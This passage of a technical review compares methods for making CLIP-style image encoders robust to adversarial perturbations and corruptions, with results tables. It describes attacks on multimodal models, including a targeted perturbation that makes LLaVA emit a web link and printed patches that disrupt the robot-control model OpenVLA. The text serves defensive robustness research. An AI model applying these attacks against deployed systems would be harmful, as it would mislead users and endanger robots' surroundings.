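In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses of TeCoA. It usually trains on ImageNet, so its loss involves only 1,000 class names and doesn't stop image vectors from shifting badly relative to other texts. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Doubling the length of one image's vector and halving another's wouldn't change the loss, but it would give very different inputs to a model that uses the vectors directly.

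Their alternative, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses no labels or text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}$, and minimises

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

PGD looks for the altered image whose vector lies furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean image, and training pulls it back. The clean image is itself within the budget, so a low loss also keeps the new encoder close to the old one on clean images. (The two encoders are identical when training begins, which makes the gradient at the clean image exactly zero, so PGD needs a random starting point.)

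Schlarmann and colleagues prove that staying close to the original vector also preserves the similarities to every text. In a slightly simplified form, for any text $t$,

$$\left|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x),\psi(t))\right|\le\frac{2\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert_2}.$$

If the original vector has length 10 and the new one lies within 0.5 of it, the similarity to any class name can change by at most 0.1, so a class that led by more than 0.2 still ranks first. The inequality holds for any two vectors, so the new vector can be that of an attacked image. It also covers class names that training never used. But it guarantees little when the distance is large, and a low FARE loss can't correct the original encoder's mistakes, because the original features are the training target.

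Pulfer and colleagues' Robustness Tokens are also meant to restore the original features. FARE instead changes the encoder's own weights and attacks the current encoder throughout training, so its robustness doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

### Replacing the encoder in a vision-language model

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are vision-language models, which write captions and answer questions about pictures. Their developers froze CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder and trained a connection from its vectors to a large language model. Because that connection fits CLIP's original vectors, a new encoder can replace the old one without further training only if it produces nearly the same vectors for clean images. FARE trains the new encoder to do this.

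Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-L/14 on ImageNet for two epochs with ten PGD steps, which they estimate took about 0.2% of the computation used to pretrain CLIP. They then put the new encoders into the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and left the rest of the model unchanged. The attack had access to all of LLaVA. It ran 100 steps at low numerical precision against each of several correct captions or answers, then ran again at higher precision on the images where it had failed.

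The table shows results for captioning images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and for answering questions from VQAv2. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100.

| Encoder and training budget | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean (%) | Questions, 2/255 (%) | Questions, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
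| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

At equal training budgets, FARE preserves much more of LLaVA's clean performance than TeCoA. Under attack, its advantage is smaller, and TeCoA does slightly better on question answering when both are trained at 4/255. The drop in clean performance also depends on the task. With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, accuracy fell by 6 points (about a twelfth) on VQAv2 and from 37.1% to 27.6% (about a quarter) on TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the picture.

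Schlarmann and colleagues also tried targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the exact output. With the original encoder, changing a street photograph by at most 4/255 made LLaVA produce a web link. None of the targeted attacks succeeded against the encoders trained at 4/255, and the researchers claim that stealthy attacks of this kind are no longer possible. That claim is too strong because they tested only certain attacks and perturbation sizes. Forcing a particular sentence is also much harder than causing any error, and under untargeted attacks at 4/255, LLaVA with the best of these encoders still got about 70% of the VQAv2 questions wrong.

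### Fine-tuning that imitates pretraining

Zero-shot classification tests the encoder more directly than captioning and question answering, which also test the language model. *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, from April 2026, proposes a method called AdvFLYP and compares several methods on 14 datasets that were not used for training. The results below are averages for CLIP's ViT-B/32, with perturbations limited to 1/255 in both training and testing. PMG-AFT, from 2024, is a version of TeCoA that also penalises departures from the original CLIP's class probabilities.

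| Method | Training images | Clean (%) | AutoAttack, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | – | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.45 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| AdvFLYP, basic | web images | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP, with penalties | web images | 55.84 | 37.74 |

AdvFLYP continues CLIP's training, but on attacked images. CLIP's original data isn't public, so AdvFLYP uses a million image-caption pairs from the public web dataset LAION-400M. PGD alters all 256 images in a batch together. The objective resembles the one AdvXL used for captioned images, but AdvFLYP starts from an ordinary CLIP. As in AdvXL, the text encoder stays frozen. Training the text encoder too lowered accuracy under AutoAttack to 33.9%.

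The full version adds two penalties. The first keeps the matching probabilities for an attacked image close to those for the clean image and to those of the original CLIP. Used alone, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.9% to 37.4%. The second does the same for the image vectors and mainly raised clean accuracy, from 54.3% to 57.5%.

The varied web data seems to matter more than the training objective. Training with CLIP's matching objective on ImageNet, with class names as captions, gave 31.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly worse than TeCoA. Generated descriptions of ImageNet images worked better than the earlier methods, but not as well as image-text pairs from the web. The full method fell to 31.8% with only 100,000 web pairs, so training on more than a million might improve it further.

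Results vary widely across the datasets in this average. On STL10, which contains everyday objects, the full AdvFLYP model classified 92.1% of clean images and 78.5% of attacked ones correctly. On photographs of aircraft models, the figures were 16.8% and 5.7%. The attack removed about 15% of the correct answers on STL10 and about two thirds of those on the aircraft photographs.

Four variants of ImageNet also test transfer by keeping its classes but changing the style of the images. They include sketches, artistic renderings and unusual viewpoints. Under PGD at 1/255, PMG-AFT reached 39.4% accuracy on ImageNet, its training domain, and AdvFLYP reached 31.2%. Under the same attack on the variants, PMG-AFT averaged 19.7% and AdvFLYP 20.6%. PMG-AFT also beat the original CLIP by 2 points on clean ImageNet images but did 9 points worse on the clean variants, so training had partly specialized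 it to ImageNet. These results support AdvFLYP's claim that ImageNet training transfers poorly, although AdvFLYP led by only 0.9 points on the attacked variants.

These comparisons are reliable only if the attack is strong. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2024) proposed TGA-ZSR in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models*. It trains the encoder to attend to the image regions that match the correct class name. In AdvFLYP's comparison, TGA-ZSR averaged 37.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD, higher than TeCoA and PMG-AFT, but only 0.07% under AutoAttack, which suggests gradient masking.

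### Adding captions to FARE

Captions can also supplement FARE's objective. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, published in July, do this with a method called DAFT. For an attacked image $z$, its own caption $t^+$ and the most similar other caption in the batch $t^-$, the loss is

$$\max\left(\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^-))-\cos(\phi(z),\psi(t^+))+0.2,\ 0\right)+0.5\,\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

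If the image's similarity is 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the other, the first term is 0.15. It reaches zero only when the correct caption leads by 0.2. The second term is FARE's loss, with half the weight. Wang, Zhang and colleagues say they are the first to use captions in adversarial training, but Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) had already used detailed image descriptions this way in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*.

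They used every method to train ViT-L/14 on COCO at 4/255. The classification results are averages over 11 other datasets, under the two gradient-based attacks from AutoAttack that Wang, Zhang and colleagues used. The caption scores are for LLaVA-1.5 on Flickr30k, which is a fairer test of transfer than COCO because the encoders weren't trained on Flickr30k.

| Encoder | Classification, clean (%) | Classification, 2/255 (%) | Classification, 4/255 (%) | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 |
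|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 83.2 | 2.1 |
| TeCoA | 40.4 | 26.9 | 16.5 | 38.6 | 8.8 |
| FARE | 58.3 | 37.7 | 21.6 | 57.7 | 16.1 |
| DAFT | 57.4 | 38.9 | 23.0 | 56.3 | 17.3 |

DAFT improves only slightly on FARE. Its gain at 2/255 is 1.2 points, or 0.7 without EuroSAT, a set of satellite images in ten classes on which both encoders did worse under attack than random guessing. Each dataset contributed only 1,000 test images, so chance could shift a single result by a point or two.

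FARE beats TeCoA by about 11 points at 2/255 in DAFT's comparison, but it trailed TeCoA by about 11 points at 1/255 in AdvFLYP's. The training images may explain part of this difference. COCO labels only 80 object types and often shows several in one picture, which gives TeCoA much poorer supervision than ImageNet does. But the images can't explain all of it, because Schlarmann and colleagues trained both methods on ImageNet and mostly found FARE ahead in LLaVA. The two comparisons also differ in model size, training budget and attack strength, with two PGD steps in one and ten in the other. FARE lost only 2.6 points of clean accuracy in AdvFLYP's comparison and 18 points in DAFT's, so the milder training may have changed the encoder too little to make it very robust. The better choice between FARE and TeCoA seems to depend on the training setup, at least for classification.

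### Robustness from a proxy model

*Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (Fu, Huang and Zhang, January 2026) uses the fact that perturbations computed on one model have limited effect on another. In the tests, ordinary CLIP models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy against perturbations of 4/255 and 8/255 computed on a CLIP with a different architecture.

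Their method, HPT-GPD, uses this to fine-tune a ViT-B/32 with help from an ordinary ViT-B/16, the proxy:

1. Attack the ViT-B/32 in its current state.
2. Give the attacked image to the frozen ViT-B/16 and record its class probabilities.
3. Train the ViT-B/32 to produce the same probabilities for the attacked image.

Training starts with a warm-up stage that uses a learning rate a thousand times lower and takes the proxy's predictions for clean images as the target. In the main stage, each epoch starts from the average of the current weights and the warm-up weights, which limits how far the model moves from the original CLIP. The proxy works like a source of labels that the current attack hasn't corrupted much. It isn't robust in the usual sense, since a direct attack on it would succeed.

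Fu and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet and tested on 16 datasets, including TinyImageNet. With perturbations of up to 1/255, HPT-GPD averaged 35.2% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 30.0% for PMG-AFT and 27.0% for TeCoA. Its clean accuracy was 57.8%, only about 2 points below the original CLIP. But under two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks, HPT-GPD's accuracy was about two thirds lower, at 11.4%, though still ahead of PMG-AFT's 5.6%.

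Fu and colleagues also tried an "adaptive" attack that used gradients from both the proxy and the target. Accuracy under this attack was 42.5%, higher than under plain PGD, so the attack was weaker and adds no evidence of robustness. The finished model doesn't contain the proxy, so an attacker has no reason to use part of the perturbation to fool it.

HPT-GPD and AdvFLYP both used ViT-B/32 at 1/255, but their scores can't be used to rank them. On Caltech-256 under AutoAttack, PMG-AFT scored 59.3% in AdvFLYP's tests and 1.5% in Fu and colleagues' tests. A difference that large for the same method must come mostly from the training data, other settings or the attack. Within each comparison, the new method beat PMG-AFT by 4 to 6 points under AutoAttack.

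### Closer agreement with human judgements

Robust encoders do better than ordinary ones on at least one kind of task even without an attack. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) tests how well encoders predict which of two images people consider more similar to a third, the reference. The encoder picks the image whose vector has the higher cosine similarity to the reference's, and random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The NIGHTS dataset contains synthetic images that differ in properties such as pose, colour and number of objects, while the BAPPS dataset contains small, distorted pieces of photographs. The attack changes the reference image by up to 4/255.

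| ViT-B/16 encoder | NIGHTS, clean (%) | NIGHTS, attacked (%) | BAPPS, clean (%) | BAPPS, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 85.1 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 0.1 |
| CLIP with FARE | 90.6 | 71.5 | 74.1 | 19.3 |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 91.9 | 79.4 | 74.0 | 27.8 |
| Original DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| DINO with FARE | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

FARE can train DINO, but TeCoA can't because DINO has no text encoder. Agreement with human judgements rose for every encoder, by 5 to 7 points for CLIP and by less for DINO. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses non-robust features, which should bring an encoder closer to human judgements. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure which features the encoders use. Under attack, the encoders still do far worse than guessing on BAPPS.

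TeCoA does better than FARE here, perhaps because FARE holds the encoder to its original features, including those that don't match human judgments. FARE did better when Croce and colleagues used the encoders to detect pornographic images by finding the most similar picture in a labelled collection. They used a convolutional CLIP encoder, ConvNeXt-B. The original detected 91.6% of unsafe images, but only 4.2% after perturbations of up to 8/255. The FARE version detected 92.2% without perturbations and 75.0% with them, and the TeCoA version 79.0% and 70.4%. The attacker in this test knew the encoder but not the labelled collection, so an attacker who knew both might do better.

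Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always destroy an encoder's robustness. When Croce and colleagues fine-tuned the FARE version of ViT-B/16 on NIGHTS, using LoRA and unattacked images, its accuracy under attack rose from 71.5% to 80.9%. This doesn't conflict with Hua and colleagues' result for full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, because LoRA changes the encoder less and choosing between two images is far easier than choosing among 256 classes. But LoRA fine-tuning on NIGHTS made the convolutional FARE encoder worse at another task, reducing the share of clean unsafe images it detected from 92.2% to 85.0%.

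### Patches in a robot's view

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. An attacker usually can't edit the camera's pixels but could put a printed patch in its view. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compute such patches using only the weights of the model's encoders. One part of their objective pushes the image tokens away from the values they would have without the patch, and another disrupts the similarities between image tokens and instruction tokens. Unlike earlier patch attacks, this one doesn't require the language model's weights or any details of the robot.

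Their defence fine-tunes the image encoder of OpenVLA, an open robot-control model, much as FARE does. It trains the encoder to produce the same features for an image with a patch as the original encoder produces for that image without the patch. A separate loss term keeps the features of clean images unchanged. FARE doesn't need that term because its attacker may leave an image unaltered, whereas a patch shared by all the images always covers part of the scene.

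Training uses every intermediate version of the patch as well as the finished one, and regularly restarts the patch from random noise so that the encoder doesn't adapt to a single pattern. Xu and colleagues report that, in a set of simulated robot tasks called LIBERO, this made OpenVLA more resistant to their own patches and to earlier ones that target the robot's movements directly. They chose OpenVLA because their attack damaged it most, so other models may gain less from the same training. The simulation also leaves out many conditions that would affect how a real camera captures a printed patch, such as changing light.

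## Does training on corrupted or augmented images help beyond those corruptions?

Training on blurred or noisy images takes far less computation than adversarial fine-tuning because it doesn't require computing attacks. It reliably improves accuracy on the same corruption. The gain on other corruptions is often small and depends mostly on how closely they resemble those used in training. Training on many kinds of alteration improves accuracy on new corruptions more than training on one, but it has done little to protect models from adversarial attacks.

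### Fine-tuning on blur or noise alone

Gao and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning six copies of a ViT-B/16 that had ordinary ImageNet training, each on 10,000 new images with a single corruption. Three copies were trained on Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 4, and three on Gaussian noise at severities 1, 2 and 4 of ImageNet-C. Training lasted at most ten epochs.

The table shows how the original model and the blur-trained copies did on 1,000 other blurred images. Top-5 and top-10 accuracy count an answer as correct if the right class is among the five or ten highest-scoring classes. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.

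| Model | Top-1 (%) | Top-5 (%) | Top-10 (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.9 | 86.0 | 90.3 | 0.054 |
| Trained on blur 1 | 72.5 | 90.5 | 94.1 | 0.046 |
| Trained on blur 2 | 74.4 | 92.2 | 95.3 | 0.054 |
| Trained on blur 4 | 75.3 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 0.055 |

With 1,000 test images, chance can shift each top-1 figure by almost 3 points either way. The gain over the original model is clear, but the difference between blur 2 and blur 4 could be due to chance. Training with noise produced the same trend on noisy images.

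Gao and colleagues note that top-1 accuracy rose more than top-10 accuracy, and infer that training made the model more certain of the correct answer. But top-10 accuracy started at 90.3% and had little room to rise. Training on blur 4 removed about 30% of the top-1 errors and 53% of the top-10 errors, so it also moved the right class into the top ten for many images where it had ranked lower. The calibration error barely changed, so confidence rose roughly as much as accuracy.

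Training on blurred images hardly changed accuracy on noisy ones, and vice versa. Neither kind of training changed accuracy on clean images much. The gains therefore can't be explained by further training on 10,000 new images alone.

Blur and noise are a hard pair for transfer, though. Blur removes fine detail and noise adds it, so there is no obvious reason to expect a model that handles one to handle the other. Gao and colleagues didn't test whether Gaussian blur helps with motion blur, or Gaussian noise with shot noise, leaving transfer within a family to future work. They tested only one model and two corruptions, so their results show that transfer can fail but not how often it does.

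### Inside the fine-tuned model

Gao and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure what had changed inside the network. This method applies the final classifier to the CLS token at an earlier layer to get a provisional prediction. On corrupted images, the correct class became the top prediction at an earlier layer, on average, in the fine-tuned models than in the original. The effect was larger for blur than for noise. All the models gave the correct class about the same probability in the early layers, but in the middle to late layers, those trained on the most severe corruption gave it a higher probability than the others.

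The network may have learned to compensate for the corruption in those layers. But the classifier was trained only on the output of the last layer, so an earlier layer could hold the same information in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect.

To see how widely the model spreads its attention, Gao and colleagues computed the entropy of each row of attention weights $A_{i,1},\dots,A_{i,T}$ over the $T$ tokens:

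$$H_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}A_{i,j}\log A_{i,j}.$$

The entropy is 0 if a token attends to only one token, 0.69 if it attends equally to two, and 5.28 if it attends equally to all 197. They averaged it over heads and tokens, and compared each clean image with its corrupted version. They interpret the sign of the difference in two opposite ways, so it is unclear whether blur concentrates attention or scatters it. For blur, the size of the difference in the later layers was greatest in the original model, so blur training seems to have made attention on blurred images more like attention on clean ones. For noise, the original model stood out only around layers 2 to 5.

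The last measurement used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from that list. Researchers use it because single features are often easier to interpret than the raw entries of a token. The basic version minimises

$$\lVert x-\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x))\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathrm{Enc}(x)\rVert_1,$$

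where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second keeps most features at zero. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with 32 times as many features as token entries (24,576 for ViT-B/16) on the output of the second-to-last layer. They then computed the cosine similarity between the features of each clean patch and those of its blurred counterpart. The similarities were distributed almost identically in the original model and the one trained on blur 4.

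The measurement doesn't quite support their conclusion that fine-tuning left the model's representations fundamentally unchanged. It compares clean and blurred images within one model, so a model could learn entirely different features and still produce the same similarities. It also covers patch tokens before the last layer, while the classifier uses the CLS token after that layer. Since the logit lens showed a change in the CLS token, the improvement may lie mainly in how the network collects information from the patches. Testing this would require an intervention, such as copying the fine-tuned model's CLS token into the original model, layer by layer.

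In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each internal feature of a ResNet-18 changed under a corruption, relative to the change in the image, and found that fewer features stayed stable in deeper layers. They then intervened by keeping either the more stable or the less stable half of the channels in the first stage, setting the others to zero, and training a new classifier on clean images. Accuracy fell less under corruption when they kept the more stable half. So early stability matters in this convolutional network, but a ViT has no comparable first stage, and its attention mixes distant patches from the start.

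### Earlier evidence from convolutional networks

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same failure of transfer years earlier. The researchers trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dogs, cars and chairs. Each network beat human observers on the distortion it was trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, did little better than guessing on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount. The reverse was also true, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people.

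Training on more distortions didn't make networks robust to ones they hadn't seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks on eight distortions each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained specifically on that noise.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian and speckle noise of tuned strength. It matched the best earlier results on ImageNet-C, including on corruptions absent from training. Training against the most damaging noise distributions, instead of fixed ones, improved the results further.

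Differences in the tests could explain much of this disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues added their uniform noise to greyscale pictures at 30% contrast, where networks not trained on noise failed almost completely. ImageNet-C includes milder severities, and three of its 15 corruptions are noise, so a high average score on it doesn't show that noise training helps with every type of corruption.

### When the test resembles the training

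Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, examined how far such averages depend on the training alterations resembling the test corruptions. Researchers normally exclude the exact test corruptions from training, but similar alterations can remain. Blending several shifted copies of a picture, for instance, looks much like motion blur. On CIFAR-10, training with such shifts reduced errors on motion blur even though no training image contained blur, while colour changes gave no benefit.

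To measure resemblance, they describe each alteration $t$ by $f(t)$, the average change it makes to the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. The distance between a training scheme and a corruption is then

$$d=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\ \big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\rVert,$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large random sample of the scheme's alterations and $c$ is a random instance of the corruption. The formula uses the closest alteration in the sample and not the average one, because networks can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, errors on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

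Researchers trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image alterations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the distance between a combination and the corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the network's error on that corruption, so networks trained on combinations closer to a corruption usually handled it better. Brightness was an exception.

Mintun and colleagues then built a new test, ImageNet-C-bar. They created 30 corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, including checkerboard masks, sparkles and concentric waves. They set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would make about as many errors on the new test as on the old one. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50. AugMix sends an image through several chains of simple operations and blends the results, Patch Gaussian adds noise to a square patch of the image, and DeepAugment distorts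 an image as it passes through another network. The noise-trained network comes from Rusak and colleagues.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Gain (points) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | – | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 3.1 | 55.7 | 2.0 |
| Images repainted in artistic styles | 52.4 | 5.7 | 55.8 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 8.8 | 56.6 | 1.1 |
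| AugMix | 49.2 | 8.9 | 52.4 | 5.3 |
| Worst-case noise | 48.8 | 9.3 | 53.9 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 17.1 | 48.3 | 9.4 |

Every method gained less on the new corruptions in ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix and Patch Gaussian were nearly tied on ImageNet-C, but AugMix kept more than half of its gain on ImageNet-C-bar, while Patch Gaussian kept only about an eighth. Patch Gaussian closely resembles the noise corruptions in ImageNet-C and glass blur, which randomly moves nearby pixels.

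Averages hide even larger differences. On one of the new corruptions, blue sample noise, worst-case noise training cut the error from 68.6% to 35.8%. But the noise-trained network did worse than the ordinary one on six of the ten new corruptions, including checkerboard masks, where its error rose from 49.4% to 56.9%. (It also used different training settings, so noise may not explain every difference.)

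A related explanation is frequency, which *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) explored earlier. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), summarizing past work in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, write that training on noise mainly helps against high-frequency corruptions. Mintun and colleagues note that frequency can affect errors independently of visual resemblance. Both explanations predict that a model trained on blur would gain little on noise, so Gao and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between them.

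Gains are often, but not always, smaller on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* reports mean corruption errors for several augmentations. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 79.4 on ImageNet-C-bar. TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen operation to each image, lowered these errors by 6.4 and 3.9 points. AugMix lowered them by 3.9 and 4.6, and MixUp by 5.0 and 8.0, apparently with the same architecture. AugMix and MixUp gained more on the unfamiliar corruptions, perhaps because they don't imitate any particular corruption closely.

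### Broader augmentation for vision transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer starts out more robust. Mintun and colleagues included a small ViT whose robustness didn't come mainly from augmentation. Its error rates were 44.5% on ImageNet-C and 41.1% on ImageNet-C-bar, both well below those of an ordinary ResNet-50.

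Siedel and colleagues tested how much augmentation adds during fine-tuning. They mixed real photographs with synthetic ones from a diffusion model and repainted some of each in the style of random paintings. Their reasoning is that synthetic images often have convincing shapes but unrealistic textures, and repainting replaces the textures. The method works on the internal features of an image network. If $c$ is a feature of the photograph and $s$ the same feature of the painting, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ taken over the picture, the new value is

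$$\sigma(s)\,\frac{c-\mu(c)}{\sigma(c)}+\mu(s).$$

Suppose a feature has mean 5 and standard deviation 2 in the photograph, and mean 1 and standard deviation 4 in the painting. A value of 7 is one standard deviation above the photograph's mean, so it becomes 5, one standard deviation above the painting's mean. A decoder then turns the altered features back into an image.

They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16 for 20 epochs on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller images, and compared it with convolutional networks. The table shows accuracy on clean images and on TinyImageNet's versions of the two corruption tests. The full method adds TrivialAugment to the repainted and synthetic images. The simpler method combines TrivialAugment with noise and random erasing.

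| Model and training | Clean (%) | Familiar test, C (%) | Dissimilar test, C-bar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ordinary | 87.86 | 54.63 | 55.97 |
| ViT-B/16, simpler recipe | 88.48 | 57.68 | 57.59 |
| ViT-B/16, full method | 88.46 | 61.99 | 59.39 |
| ResNeXt, ordinary | 63.76 | 21.56 | 30.47 |
| ResNeXt, simpler recipe | 68.53 | 34.40 | 36.49 |
| ResNeXt, full method | 76.46 | 47.33 | 44.23 |

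The full method raised the transformer's accuracy by 7.4 points on the familiar corruptions and by 3.4 on the dissimilar ones, with no loss on clean images. This is the best evidence here that broad augmentation during fine-tuning helps a vision transformer beyond the usual benchmark, though the gain was again about half as large on the dissimilar corruptions. ResNeXt gained 26 and 14 points, but it started from a much lower accuracy, and the ordinary ViT still beat the best ResNeXt on both tests.

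The ViT does better on familiar corruptions mostly because its clean accuracy is higher, since both models kept about 62% of their clean accuracy on those corruptions. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs for each method, chosen partly by robustness, so gains of a point or two may be unreliable. Repainting also makes training two to three times slower.

Yang and colleagues tried a method that adds almost no computation. During the first few epochs, it finds the channels in a network's first stage that respond most consistently to clean and corrupted images, and replaces the other channels with flipped and shuffled copies of the consistent ones. With ViT-Tiny on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the mean corruption error fell from 76.2 to 76.1 on the familiar corruptions and from 72.7 to 70.5 on the dissimilar ones. With ResNet-50 on the full dataset, it fell by 4.3 and 1.2 points,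 respectively. Selecting stable early channels seems to help convolutional networks more, at least on the familiar corruptions.

### Recovering clean features from distorted images

The training target can also be another model's output instead of a label. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) starts with two copies of a DINO ViT-B/16. The frozen copy (the teacher) receives a clean image, the other (the student) receives a distorted version, and training pulls the student's output towards the teacher's. FARE does much the same with attacked images, but this method uses random distortions, so training requires no attack.

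The student is trained to match the teacher's CLS token, its patch tokens, and the CLS token's attention to each patch. After 25 epochs without labels, Alexis and colleagues fine-tuned the student on labelled distorted images. They compared it with an ordinary DINO encoder that received only the labelled fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy at the most severe setting of each distortion, for 100 ImageNet classes and for STL-10, a dataset of everyday objects.

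| Distortion | ImageNet-100, labels only (%) | ImageNet-100, with distillation (%) | STL-10, labels only (%) | STL-10, with distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of pixels removed | 78.26 | 81.94 | 69.51 | 90.99 |
| Gaussian noise | 82.56 | 84.64 | 79.95 | 92.11 |
| Gaussian blur | 80.08 | 83.94 | 86.22 | 90.35 |

Distillation added 2 to 4 points on ImageNet-100 and 4 to 21 on STL-10. Part of the STL-10 gain may come from extra training, because the distilled encoder had already trained on about 130,000 distorted ImageNet images, while STL-10 has only 5,000 training images.

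These results show transfer between datasets, not between corruptions, because Alexis and colleagues trained a separate encoder for each distortion and tested it on that distortion. When they tested stronger versions than those in training, both the distilled encoder and the one trained on labels alone got worse, but the distilled encoder still performed better. They leave handling unknown or mixed corruptions with a single model to future work.

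Another option is to adapt the model after deployment, when the corruption is known. CLIP shows why this might be necessary. In *Uniformity First*, Adachi, Yamaguchi and Hamagami (2025) tested a ViT-B/16 CLIP without fine-tuning and found that its accuracy fell from 67.0% on ImageNet to an average of 23.1% on ImageNet-C. On the three kinds of noise, accuracy was only 6% to 8%. Naming the corruption in the text prompts didn't help.

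Adachi and colleagues found that the vectors of corrupted images bunch together, which leaves less information to separate the classes. Their method updates a small LoRA module on unlabelled test images, first to spread the vectors out and then to make the predictions more confident. This improved accuracy on many types of corruption. The method doesn't require guessing the corruption in advance, but it needs a stream of test images from the new conditions and extra computation while the model is in use.

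### Augmentation with computed perturbations

Pyramid adversarial training, which Herrmann and colleagues introduced in 2021, combines augmentation with adversarial training. It computes a perturbation at several scales. At the finest scale, each pixel changes separately, while at coarser scales a whole block of pixels changes together, somewhat like a change in lighting. The model trains on the clean image and the altered one, with the loss

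$$\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\,\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta),\qquad \delta=\sum_{s}m_s\,\delta_s,$$

where $\delta_s$ is the perturbation at scale $s$, limited to a fixed range, and $m_s$ sets how strongly it counts. Unlike the standard adversarial objective, this one includes the clean image, and its main aim is better accuracy on ordinary and naturally altered pictures.

*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) replaces the separate perturbation for each image with one that all images share. The backward pass that updates the weights also provides the gradient for updating this perturbation, so the attack needs no extra passes. In one comparison, clean accuracy rose from 72.9% to 73.5% with separate perturbations and to 74.9% with the shared one. Training took 36.5 hours with separate perturbations and 26.6 with the shared one. With a stronger baseline of 79.8%,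 the shared perturbation added less than half a point.

Standard adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so even a small increase is notable. However, the comparison covers clean accuracy and training time, not performance on ImageNet-C or under attack. Because a shared perturbation is a weak attack, training on it may do little to improve robustness to PGD.

### Corruption gains under attack

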